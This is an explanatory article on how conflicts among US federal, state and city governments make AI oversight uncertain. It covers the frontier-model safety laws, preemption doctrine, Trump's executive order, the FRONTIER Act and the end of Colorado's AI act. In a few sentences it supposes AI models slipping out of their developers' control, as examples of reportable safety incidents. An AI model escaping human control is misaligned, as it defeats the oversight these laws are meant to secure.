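# How conflicts between national, state and local governments make AI oversight uncertain

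## Which governments have authority over AI, and what makes oversight uncertain

Governments oversee artificial intelligence (AI) by making rules for the companies that build or use it, checking whether those companies comply, and penalizing those that don't. In most large countries, several governments do this work. In the United States, the federal government, the states and some cities all claim authority over AI, and they disagree about who may make the rules and whose rules should take precedence. Both a company that breaks an AI rule and the people the rule should protect may find it hard to predict what will happen.

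Federalism is a constitutional division of power between a national government and states, provinces or regions that have their own authority. The US federal government therefore cannot simply order Illinois to repeal a law. Germany, Canada and India are also federations. Multilevel governance is a broader term for any arrangement in which governments at several levels share or dispute authority over the same matter. It includes the European Union, which is not a federation, and American cities, which have only the powers their states give them.

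Even an ordinary software sale can fall under several of these governments at once, because each ties its rules to something within its own borders. Suppose a company in Texas sells a bank in New York City a program that ranks job applicants. Federal civil-rights law forbids the bank to discriminate in hiring, whatever tool it uses, and New York State has its own anti-discrimination law. A city ordinance, Local Law 144, allows an employer to use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and requires the employer to notify applicants. The vendor is also subject to Texas law.

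The same holds for the largest AI models. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers any such model "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Its rules apply to a company that trains its model in Tennessee and has its offices in San Francisco once New Yorkers use the product.

### Who holds what in December 2026

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute, as Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* reported in late October 2026. Older federal laws on discrimination, fraud and product safety also apply to AI. Most new federal action has aimed to restrain the states. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome", according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).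 The order also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws. The White House exempted state laws against fraud and laws that protect consumers and children. In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Congress has not enacted it.

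An executive order is a weak way to displace state AI laws. The law professor Rubenstein writes in *Federalism & Algorithms* that federal law can displace state law (lawyers call this preemption), but the absence of federal law cannot. The privacy group EPIC has used a similar argument to contest every federal move against state AI laws since December 2025, saying that neither a president nor an agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

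The binding rules written specifically for AI come mainly from the states. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. California and New York both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and both count a developer as large if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. The Illinois law closely follows those definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

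| Government | Law | Main duties | In effect from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | Large developers publish and follow a safety framework; frontier developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days | January 1, 2026 |
| New York | Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours; large developers register with a state office | January 1, 2027 |
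| Illinois | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) | Similar duties; large developers also hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 | January 1, 2027 |
| Texas | Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA, HB 149) | Nobody may develop or deploy AI with the intent to cause certain harms, such as inciting self-harm or discriminating unlawfully | January 1, 2026 |
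| New York City | Local Law 144 | Employers obtain a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools and notify applicants | City enforcement began July 2023 |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets out the California duties, and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) gives their starting date. The January 2027 date for New York comes from the state's legal code, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) gives the Illinois timetable, and the think tank FREOPP gives the Texas date.

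Colorado's legislature passed a broad AI act in 2024 that required impact assessments, disclosures to the people affected and records of how AI systems reach decisions. It then postponed the act and later rewrote it, while opponents went to court.

The European Union has a single AI law, the AI Act, which applies directly in all 27 member states. The European Commission supervises the makers of general-purpose models, and national authorities enforce most of the rest.

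Rubenstein calls an arrangement like the American one "AI federalism by default", in which the federal government regulates little, states fill the gaps, and courts settle the disputes. He contrasts it with federalism "by design", in which Congress sets national standards or divides the work between federal and state agencies. He expected the default to last for the foreseeable future, and nothing Congress did in 2026 has proved him wrong.

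### Variation and uncertainty

Politicians and lobbyists who criticize state AI laws usually complain of a patchwork, meaning different rules in different places. A patchwork can be complicated but still fully predictable. California gives frontier developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident (for example, losing control of a model, resulting in a death) to report it. New York will give them 72 hours, starting as soon as they have enough information to reasonably believe an incident has happened. A developer subject to both laws can plan for the shorter deadline.

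Contradictory rules do not necessarily create uncertainty. If one state required chatbots to check users' ages and a neighboring state prohibited it, a company would have to run two versions of its product, perhaps at great expense, but it would know what each state required and the consequences of refusing. A country with only one AI rule can still leave companies unsure whether they must comply if the rule is being challenged in court. Colorado's act has put companies in something like this position.

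How much state AI rules differ depends on the subject, and on frontier models they differ little. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) found that the three statutes are very similar in scope and substance, apart from the Illinois audits. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study of frontier rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, also places bills in Michigan and Massachusetts within an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. Some people who are usually wary of regulation support this approach too. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the free-market American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

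The complaint about regulatory burden is stronger for state AI laws other than the frontier laws. FREOPP counts 24 AI-related laws from California's 2024 and 2025 sessions alone, on subjects from training data to companion chatbots, each with its own definitions and penalties. A small firm that sells to consumers in several states may well find that burdensome.

But trying to reduce the burden of varied laws can increase uncertainty about them. While the executive order aims to reduce variation, its threats against the states also give companies reason to doubt that existing laws will last, until a statute or court ruling settles the matter.

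### From breach to penalty

An oversight outcome is what finally happens to a company that breaks an AI rule, which may be nothing, an inquiry, a change in practice, or a penalty that stands. For a penalty to stand, the rule must be in force, someone must detect the breach, the enforcer must act on it, and the penalty must survive appeals and negotiation.

Give each link a probability, on the assumption that the links before it have held, and the chance of a standing penalty is their product. With made-up but not absurd values:

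0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.084

That is about one breach in twelve. If the rule were certain to be in force, the first figure would become 1 and the product 0.12, or about one in eight. Most of these laws are too new for anyone to have measured the real values, so the arithmetic only illustrates how the factors combine. Legal doubt is one weakness among several. In this example, doubling the chance of detection from 0.3 to 0.6 while the legal doubt remained would raise the product to 0.168, a bigger gain than removing the doubt altogether.

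Legal doubt makes oversight harder to predict as well as weaker, because a court that strikes down a rule strikes it down for everybody, whereas detection succeeds or fails case by case. Suppose companies commit 100 separate breaches of the same rule. If the rule is certainly in force, the expected number of penalties that stand is 12, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from that average) of about 3. If the rule has only a 0.7 chance of being valid, the expected number falls to 8.4, but the standard deviation rises to about 6 because there is a 0.3 chance that no penalties stand. A short-staffed agency also weakens oversight, but fairly predictably, since companies can count on getting away with most breaches.

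The links also affect one another. A state attorney general who expects to lose in court may decide not to bring the case. If the dispute over the rule cut the chance of action from 0.5 to 0.3 as well, the product would drop to about 0.05, or one breach in twenty.

Conflicts between governments affect oversight at different stages. Lawsuits and overrides by a higher government both affect the first stage, whether a rule is in force at all. Federal law can override state laws, and California's act, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law preempts it. States can override city rules in the same way. California voids city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois has reserved all AI regulation to the state.

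Detection depends on staff and information, and small governments are short of both. California's officials will learn of most incidents from developers or from employees, whom the act protects if they report dangers. New York's oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, a little over three months before the law takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The Illinois audits should help from 2028, because auditors can look inside a company. City governments may be in an even weaker position. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (Dedyaev, 2026) describes local governments as relying on informal and inconsistent methods of accountability because they lack capacity. Its thirty cases concern AI that governments use themselves, so they offer only suggestive evidence of how well a city could police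 a company.

Poor coordination also weakens detection. California's act lets officials share incident reports with the federal government and state agencies, but it does not list other states. New York's office may share reports with other government bodies at its discretion. Unless a developer has to report an incident in both states, whether a report made in California reaches New York will depend partly on officials' habits.

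The third link, whether the enforcer acts, depends on who holds the power to enforce. Under delegated enforcement, as in much of the European system, one level of government writes the rule and another applies it, so the result depends on the will and budget of the agency that applies it. In California and Illinois, only the state attorney general can sue for the penalties, so no one else can seek them if that office declines. New York divides enforcement between two offices. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), while the state's Department of Financial Services registers developers and can itself levy $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file.

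Concurrent enforcement, where two or more governments may act against the same conduct by the same company, can strengthen this link. If two enforcers each had an even chance of acting and decided independently, the chance that at least one would act would be 0.75. Using that figure in the chain above gives 0.126, slightly better than the result for a single enforcer with an undisputed rule. But real enforcers watch each other, and one may well hold back because the other has acted.

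At the last link, a company can still contest the penalty in court even after the rule itself has survived. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and New York's and Illinois's rise to $3 million for repeat violations. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Multiplying that $1 million by 0.084 gives an expected cost of at most $84,000 per breach, which would matter little to a developer that cared only about fines. These laws therefore probably get much of whatever force they have from publicity and from the other oversight outcomes, an inquiry or a changed practice, which need fewer links to hold.

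Regulatory arbitrage means arranging where or how an activity is done so that a weaker rule or enforcer applies. A company doing this looks for the place where the product of all four numbers in the chain is smallest. New York makes this harder by regulating based on where a model operates, since a developer would have to give up New York customers to escape the state's rules.

### Why pandemics and pollution are the comparison

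AI laws have produced few enforcement records so far, so most of the evidence on how conflicts between levels of government turn out has to come from older fields. The closest matches are pandemic response and environmental regulation, where several levels of government have authority over the same conduct. During COVID-19, American governors closed businesses, counties and cities issued mask orders, and federal agencies controlled borders and approved vaccines. Under the Clean Air Act, the federal Environmental Protection Agency sets air-quality standards, and the states do most of the permitting and inspecting. In both fields, one state's lax rules can affect its neighbors, because infections and smoke cross state lines. Researchers could also measure results, using daily counts of COVID-19 cases and deaths by county, and decades of air-monitor readings alongside records of inspections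 and fines.

As in older fields of regulation, governments have overlapping authority over AI, and its effects cross borders. Unlike those fields, AI has no instrument that counts harms county by county, and software is much easier to move than a power plant. Findings from the older fields are therefore a better guide to mechanisms, such as what happens to inspections when one government writes the rules and another applies them, than to how large the effects on AI will be.

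## How national law can override state law

Article VI of the US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. A state law that conflicts with a federal one stays on the books, but nobody can enforce it, however much the state spends on detecting breaches. Whether federal law overrides, or preempts, a state law in a given case depends on what Congress wrote and how judges interpret it.

### Express, field and conflict preemption

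Congress can write a clause that forbids state laws on a subject, which lawyers call express preemption. Courts must then decide how far the clause reaches. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 stops states from enforcing laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services. It mentions neither advertising nor consumer protection, yet the Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that state attorneys general could not use ordinary consumer-protection law against misleading fare advertisements.

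Field preemption can apply even when a federal statute has no clause overriding state law. If Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left the states no room, state laws on that subject are invalid even if they agree with federal law. In 2012, the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona law on this basis because it made it a state crime for immigrants to break federal registration rules. A federal field can have unexpected limits, though. Nuclear safety is a federal field, but in 1983 the Court let California keep a moratorium on new nuclear plants because the state had justified it on economic grounds. AI is hardly a federal field at present because Congress has regulated so little of it.

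Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both laws at once, which seldom happens. If federal law required an incident report within 72 hours and California allowed 15 days, a developer could satisfy both by reporting early. Courts also set aside state rules that obstruct Congress's goals, a looser test that gives judges much more discretion. Federal safety rules once let carmakers choose among several kinds of passenger restraint. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court rejected an injured driver's claim that Honda should have fitted an airbag, because a state duty to fit one would have taken away that choice. The auto-safety statute had a savings clause, a provision that preserves some state law, for claims like hers, but the Court held that it did not prevent ordinary conflict preemption.

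### Floors and ceilings

Congress also decides how far states may go beyond federal standards. The Clean Air Act sets a floor for factories and power plants, so states may impose stricter standards than the federal ones but not weaker ones. For new cars it sets a ceiling, so states may not write their own emission standards, except that California may do so with a waiver from the Environmental Protection Agency, and other states may then copy California's standards.

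A federal ceiling on AI regulation limits how strict state laws can be. If Congress pairs the ceiling with a strong federal rule, that rule replaces the state rules, but otherwise the state rules are removed with nothing in their place. Critics of federal AI bills have raised this concern. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June 2026 draft would turn the current floor of state AI legislation into a federal ceiling. He uses "floor" loosely, because state laws set a minimum only for the companies they cover, but his worry about the ceiling is fair.

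### What Washington cannot do

Congress can make a state law unenforceable, but it cannot give the state orders. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not make local sheriffs run background checks on gun buyers. *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) extended the rule to prohibitions, striking down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting. The Court explained that a federal law can preempt state law only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives Congress and regulates private parties rather than states. The airline clause passes this test even though it is addressed to the states, because in effect it gives airlines a right to set fares free of state control.

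Congress could therefore exempt AI developers from New York's reporting requirement, but it could not order New York's legislators to repeal it or make California's attorney general collect reports for the Commerce Department.

Congress often gets around this limit by offering states money on condition that they change their laws. It must state the condition clearly beforehand, relate it to the purpose of the money, and not coerce the state. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) the Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) it rejected a threat to take away all of a state's Medicaid money, which made up more than a tenth of the average state's budget. The Court has never said where between those two cases persuasion becomes coercion.

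Even when Congress has not acted, a state law can fail under the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Courts infer from the clause that states may not unduly obstruct that commerce. In the leading case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), producers challenged California's ban on the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in narrow crates. The ban applies wherever the farm is, and Californians import nearly all their pork, so the producers argued that the state was in effect regulating farms across the country. The Supreme Court refused to strike down the ban merely because it had large effects outside the state.

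Courts still apply two tests after *Ross*. A law that discriminates against out-of-state businesses is almost always invalid. Under the *Pike* test, named after a 1970 case, a law that treats all businesses alike is invalid only if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. The justices disagreed about how to apply *Pike*, and four of them would have let the pork producers continue their case.

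The frontier laws are in a fairly strong position under both tests. New York's act treats developers in San Francisco and Manhattan the same. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so a state rule about training would affect every user, but after *Ross* that effect alone does not make the rule unconstitutional. Publishing a safety framework and filing incident reports costs little for a company with $500 million in revenue. A state rule that forced developers to retrain their models would be more vulnerable to challenge, especially before judges who take *Pike* seriously.

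### The federal campaign against state AI laws

The largest attempt so far to override state AI laws was a moratorium in the 2025 budget bill. The House version relied on Congress's power over interstate commerce to bar states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. The Senate was using a budget procedure that excludes provisions without a real effect on federal money, so senators rewrote the ban as a condition on federal grants from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program.

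The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, argued that the Senate's revised text was still a blanket ban. It also calculated that the condition applied to more than the $500 million the bill added to BEAD, and probably to the whole $42.5 billion program. If so, states that had already planned around that money would have had a good argument that the condition came too late. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee cosponsored a five-year compromise, then turned against it, saying Congress should first pass its own protections for children and privacy. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Trahan (2026) recounts in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that the White House then tried and failed to put the ban into a defense bill.

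In November 2025, President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). He then issued Executive Order 14365 on December 11.

An executive order cannot preempt state law by itself. The Constitution makes itself, treaties and laws made under it supreme, and Congress makes those laws. A president can displace state law only by using a power granted by a statute or the Constitution. In 1952 the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War because neither source gave him that power. Likewise, a federal agency's regulation can preempt state law only within the authority that Congress delegated to the agency. Since Congress has delegated no general power over AI, the order tells federal officials to use powers they already have.

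The order's litigation task force uses the Justice Department's ordinary power to sue. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law breaches the Commerce Clause, conflicts with an existing federal law or is unlawful on some other ground. *Ross* has weakened the Commerce Clause argument against laws that treat in-state and out-of-state companies alike. The department has joined a lawsuit against Colorado's AI act, but the order gave the court no new reason to strike the act down.

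Trump also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws. Listing a law does not invalidate it. The list is meant to give the task force targets and identify states for the order's broadband condition. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reports that these states could lose some of their remaining BEAD "non-deployment" funds, the money left over after a state has paid for building networks. The condition has a weak legal basis because only Congress can attach a new condition to its grants, and it wrote nothing about AI laws into the 2021 statute that created BEAD. The order itself directs officials to withhold money only as far as federal law allows.

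By December 2026 the order had not displaced any of the three frontier laws. California's took effect three weeks after Trump signed the order, and Illinois passed its own the following year. The order may have had more influence on bills that never passed. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes the administration pressing Republican allies directly in states such as Florida and Utah. Such pressure needs no legal basis, so courts will not rule on it.

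The White House's legislative framework of March 20, 2026, which the order had called for, recommends that Congress stop states from regulating AI development, while leaving them their general laws, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. Its only legal basis is the president's right to propose legislation, and it binds no one. Congress had not enacted it by December. Jung, of the think tank TechFreedom, argued in June that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, records that the Republican Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill before he persuaded Lori Trahan, in exchange for a set of federal duties for developers.

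On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, proposed a policy statement. The order had told the agency to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. The theory is that a state forces a company to deceive its customers if it makes the company change an accurate answer, for example to avoid a discriminatory result.

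Even a final FTC policy statement would be a weak basis for preemption. The federal ban on deception has no clause displacing state consumer-protection laws and has existed alongside them for decades. In *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), the Supreme Court held that an agency can preempt state law only through actions that carry the force of law, and a policy statement only announces how the agency reads a statute. Judges might find the FTC's reasoning persuasive, but they would not have to follow it. The theory also has little to do with the frontier laws, since a duty to report an accident does not change what a model tells its users.

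### The FRONTIER Act

A statute would have the force these measures lack. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026, with four cosponsors from both parties. The bill grew out of their June draft, the Great American AI Act. Its preemption clause covers fewer subjects than the draft's three-year override, but it has no end date.

Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) forbids states and cities from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and reporting of safety incidents to government. These areas are the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

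Which state laws the bill would override depends on the meaning of the word "new". It could refer to time, so that existing laws survive and only later ones are overridden. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, describes the bill as taking precedence over new state laws "going forward". But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at statutes such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which already exist. *Congress moves at tech pace* accepts the summary's reading and describes "a bold bet" to displace those laws with a federal version that might not survive review in court.

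"New" could also mean additional, in which case a state might be able to enforce a duty that copies the federal one but not one that goes beyond it. "Adopt or enforce" might suggest that the clause covers existing laws, but a ban on enforcing only future laws would use the same words. Judges who start from the statutory text may give a sponsor's summary little weight. The Illinois legislature wrote its audit duty in 2026, but the audits begin in 2028, so if Congress passed the bill in 2027, lawyers could argue about whether that duty was new.

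The ban also covers more companies than the federal duties that would replace state law. Those duties apply only above the 10<sup>26</sup>-operation threshold that the states also use, and the most demanding apply only to the companies that spend the most. Section 9 protects any entity that builds, trains or owns an AI model, unless it only deploys one. A developer just below the threshold would not have to file federal incident reports, and no state could require them. The bill lets a new under secretary of commerce raise the federal thresholds by regulation, and each increase would free more companies from federal duties without restoring the states' authority.

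The ban's timing could create another gap. Section 9 sets no delay, so the ban would apply from enactment, while the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports and large developers would have at least a year to publish safety frameworks and hire auditors. If the clause does cover existing laws, developers could spend up to six months with no working duty to report incidents to any regulator.

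The savings clauses in section 9(c) preserve four kinds of state law:

- generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers;
- rules for those who use or deploy AI, including consumer-protection and civil-rights laws, as long as they put no substantive obligations on developers over how they develop, train, evaluate or release models;
- laws that protect minors from harm by AI systems;
- rules on state governments' own purchase and use of AI.

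Some tougher kinds of state regulation, such as laws that make developers liable for harm or require them to be able to shut a model down, fall outside the three subject areas of disclosure, audits and incident reports. State protection for whistleblowers probably survives too, which matters because the sponsors dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections from the new bill, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

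Conflict preemption could still threaten these laws. Section 9(c) protects state powers only from "this section", and elsewhere the bill lets the secretary of commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A company facing a state shutdown order could argue, as Honda did over airbags, that the state was obstructing a federal scheme. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill as a national, risk-based framework, which would slightly help the company's case.

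The narrower clause drew a warmer reaction than the June draft. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes independent audits of AI companies, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, according to Capitol Releases, though she still wanted changes. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees the day it was introduced. A month later, cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a committee vote in September, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Congress had not passed the bill by early December, and it will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

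After Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November's elections, Trahan proposed changing the preemption clause to set a minimum standard that states could exceed. Her updated bill, which she outlined on December 1, would also give independent evaluators embedded access to the largest AI companies, require reports of near misses, and let the government order a pause when a developer fails to control catastrophic risk. President Trump, who has spent a year trying to remove state AI laws, could veto a bill that preserved them.

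### One reporting duty under four kinds of federal law

Suppose a state requires developers of frontier models used by its residents to report any critical safety incident to a state office within 72 hours, much as New York will. A developer reports one after ten days, and the state attorney general sues.

| Federal law | What happens to the state's suit | What a court would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
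| None | It goes ahead | Whether the burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds the benefit to the state, and whether the duty breaches any other constitutional limit |
| A ceiling, such as section 9(b) | It probably fails | Whether "new" excludes a duty that is older than the federal act, or one that merely copies it |
| A ceiling with savings clauses | It depends on how the state framed the duty | Whether the law targets AI developers, and whether it regulates the making of a model or its use |
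| A floor | It goes ahead if the state duty is at least as strict | What counts as more protective, if the state and federal duties differ |

Under the ceiling, the developer could still owe a penalty for the delay. The FRONTIER Act requires reports to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and it lets state attorneys general opt in to receive those reports and sue over violations. Because opting in is voluntary, the bill avoids the *Printz* rule against forcing state officials to enforce federal law. The penalty is up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. If the developer also reported to the Commerce Department seven days late, it could owe up to $7 million, more than New York's $3 million maximum for a repeat violation. But a developer below the federal threshold would owe nothing under either law.

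A state could also redraft its duty to fit the savings clauses. It might require every company that runs computer systems in the state to report serious security breaches within 72 hours, or require hospitals to report failures of the AI models they use. A company that both trains a model and runs its own chatbot is harder to classify. It counts as a developer because the bill's definition excludes only companies that solely deploy models, but the state may still regulate its chatbot as a deployment. If the model escapes the company's control while serving customers, the state will treat the incident as a matter of use, while the company will argue that it concerns how the model was evaluated and released. The bill gives judges little guidance for settling that dispute.

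A federal floor leaves the state with the most power, but it can be unclear whether a state law is stricter than the federal one. For example, a state law might cover near misses, which the federal law does not, but start its 72-hour clock only once the developer has confirmed an incident, while the federal clock starts when the developer reasonably believes one has occurred. The state law would then be stricter about what must be reported but looser about when. Normally the developer could obey both laws by reporting early to the federal government and later to the state. Which law is stricter overall starts to matter if Congress lets a stricter state law replace the federal duty, to spare companies from filing twice, or if it overrides any state law that is less protective.

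Congress has taken different approaches to who compares state law with federal law. The federal medical privacy rules leave stricter state laws in force, and a regulation lists six criteria for "more stringent" that judges can apply one provision at a time. California determines whether its car standards, taken together, are at least as protective as the federal ones, and the Environmental Protection Agency can refuse a waiver if that determination is arbitrary.

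Under the trucking safety statute, the US transportation secretary decides whether states can enforce their own safety rules, and can override even a stricter state rule if it adds no safety benefit or burdens interstate commerce too much. In 2008 the federal agency that exercises this power refused to set aside California's meal and rest breaks for truck drivers, reasoning that general labor rules were outside its authority. In 2018, under another administration, the agency found that it did have the authority and blocked California from enforcing the breaks for drivers covered by federal hours-of-service rules, although the basic break requirements had not changed. A federal appeals court upheld the 2018 decision in 2021.

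## What happens while a law's validity is disputed

The federal agency's decision on rest breaks applied to California's truck drivers for two years before the appeals court upheld it. If the court had overturned the decision, it could not have given the drivers back the breaks they had missed.

Challenges to AI laws can take just as long. Until the final ruling, a law may stay in force, a judge may suspend it, or the state may agree not to apply it, and companies and legislators have to act on whichever happens. Colorado's AI act ended during such a wait, and no judge ever ruled on its validity.

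### How Colorado's AI act ended

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act on May 17, 2024, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026). The act covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make or substantially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and schooling. It required developers and deployers (the businesses that use a system) to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. This included disparate impact, where a tool applies the same formula to everyone but rejects far more women than men, for example. Deployers also had to run a risk-management program and assess each system's likely impact.

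Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) recounts that Polis signed the law with misgivings about what he called a "complex compliance regime". Legislators could not agree on how to simplify it, so in August 2025 they postponed its start from February 1 to June 30, 2026. In March 2026 Polis released a framework that dropped the bias audits and detailed mitigation plans in favor of transparency notices.

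On April 9, xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the Grok models, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court. xAI (2026) argued that the act would force AI systems to reflect the state's opinions on controversial subjects, violating the First Amendment. It also claimed the act was too vague, burdened interstate commerce and violated the Equal Protection Clause, which requires states to treat people equally under the law.

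The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on April 24, with a narrower argument than xAI's that rested on equal protection alone. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument's two parts. The department claimed that the act compelled discrimination, because a company liable for unintended disparities would adjust its system by race or sex to remove them. It also claimed that the act authorized discrimination, by exempting tools used solely to widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The department could join because xAI had made its own equal-protection claim, and the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the federal government join any such case that the US attorney general certifies as important to the public.

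That same day the two sides jointly asked the court to pause the case. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on April 27, eighteen days after xAI sued, without considering whether the act was constitutional. He barred Weiser from opening any enforcement action or investigation over violations that occur up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, which xAI had not yet filed. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, he found that a pause would save the parties money and the court time, would not hurt anyone outside the case, and would serve the public interest.

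The legislature then passed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, which Polis signed on May 14. It removed the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programs and the impact assessments. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that with the first he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time". Under the new law, if an automated score materially influences a bank's decision to refuse a loan in Colorado, the bank will have to explain the system's role within 30 days. The applicant can ask to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person reconsider the decision.

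Washington was only partly responsible for the act's end. Polis had wanted changes for two years, and his framework came out before xAI sued. Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the original act, predicted in late April that a rewrite would pass before the start date, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). But the pause left the act's supporters with much less to bargain with. Before April 27, opponents who blocked a compromise would have faced the original act on June 30. Afterwards, they faced a law that the state could not enforce.

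### A law in effect that nobody can enforce

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires the attorney general to adopt rules on its notices and consumer rights by that date. He published a draft in August and an interim draft in October, and held a hearing on October 26.

Chung's order also covers any law from the 2026 session that replaced or amended the original, so the state cannot enforce the new law either until the pause ends. xAI has to file its motion within 28 days after the state adopts final rules. As of mid-November it had filed nothing, and the only new docket entry since April concerned a lawyer leaving the case. If Weiser adopted final rules on December 20, xAI would have until January 17. If the judge then took three months to rule, the state could begin enforcing the law against breaches that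 occurred after May 1, 2027. It could never punish earlier breaches unless the court changed its order. Weiser is term-limited, and his successor, who takes office in January, will decide how hard to defend the law.

Lawyers who advise companies have read the situation differently. Cooper and his colleagues at the firm Jenner & Block described the pause as protecting xAI, but the order has no such limit and seems to protect every company. Davis Wright Tremaine counted the 28 days from the new law's enactment and expected xAI's motion by June 11, but xAI did not file one by then. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) treats the January start as depending on whether the rules are finished, though the statute's duties for developers begin on January 1 regardless. Companies that rely on different readings could reach different views of what they risk next spring.

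xAI will also need new arguments. The replacement has no definition of algorithmic discrimination and no diversity exemption, so both of the Justice Department's objections have lost their target. xAI could still say that the notices force companies to speak, or that nobody can tell when a system "materially influences" a decision. The federal campaign has been slow to notice the change: in July, Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that a federal proposal against state AI laws still singled out the Colorado act that the state had already repealed.

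### Two laws that stayed in force

xAI has challenged two other state laws without managing to suspend either. Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, which generates realistic images of a person's intimate parts from a picture that doesn't show them. The ban took effect on August 1, 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* sets out the sequence. xAI sued on July 27 and two days later asked for an emergency order. The judge refused on July 31, because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, a delay that suggested the harm was not immediate.

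He refused a longer-lasting injunction on September 4, citing the same delay and a lack of irreparable harm. He also found "without hesitation" that the balance of hardships favored the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on its main argument, free speech. xAI appealed the same day.

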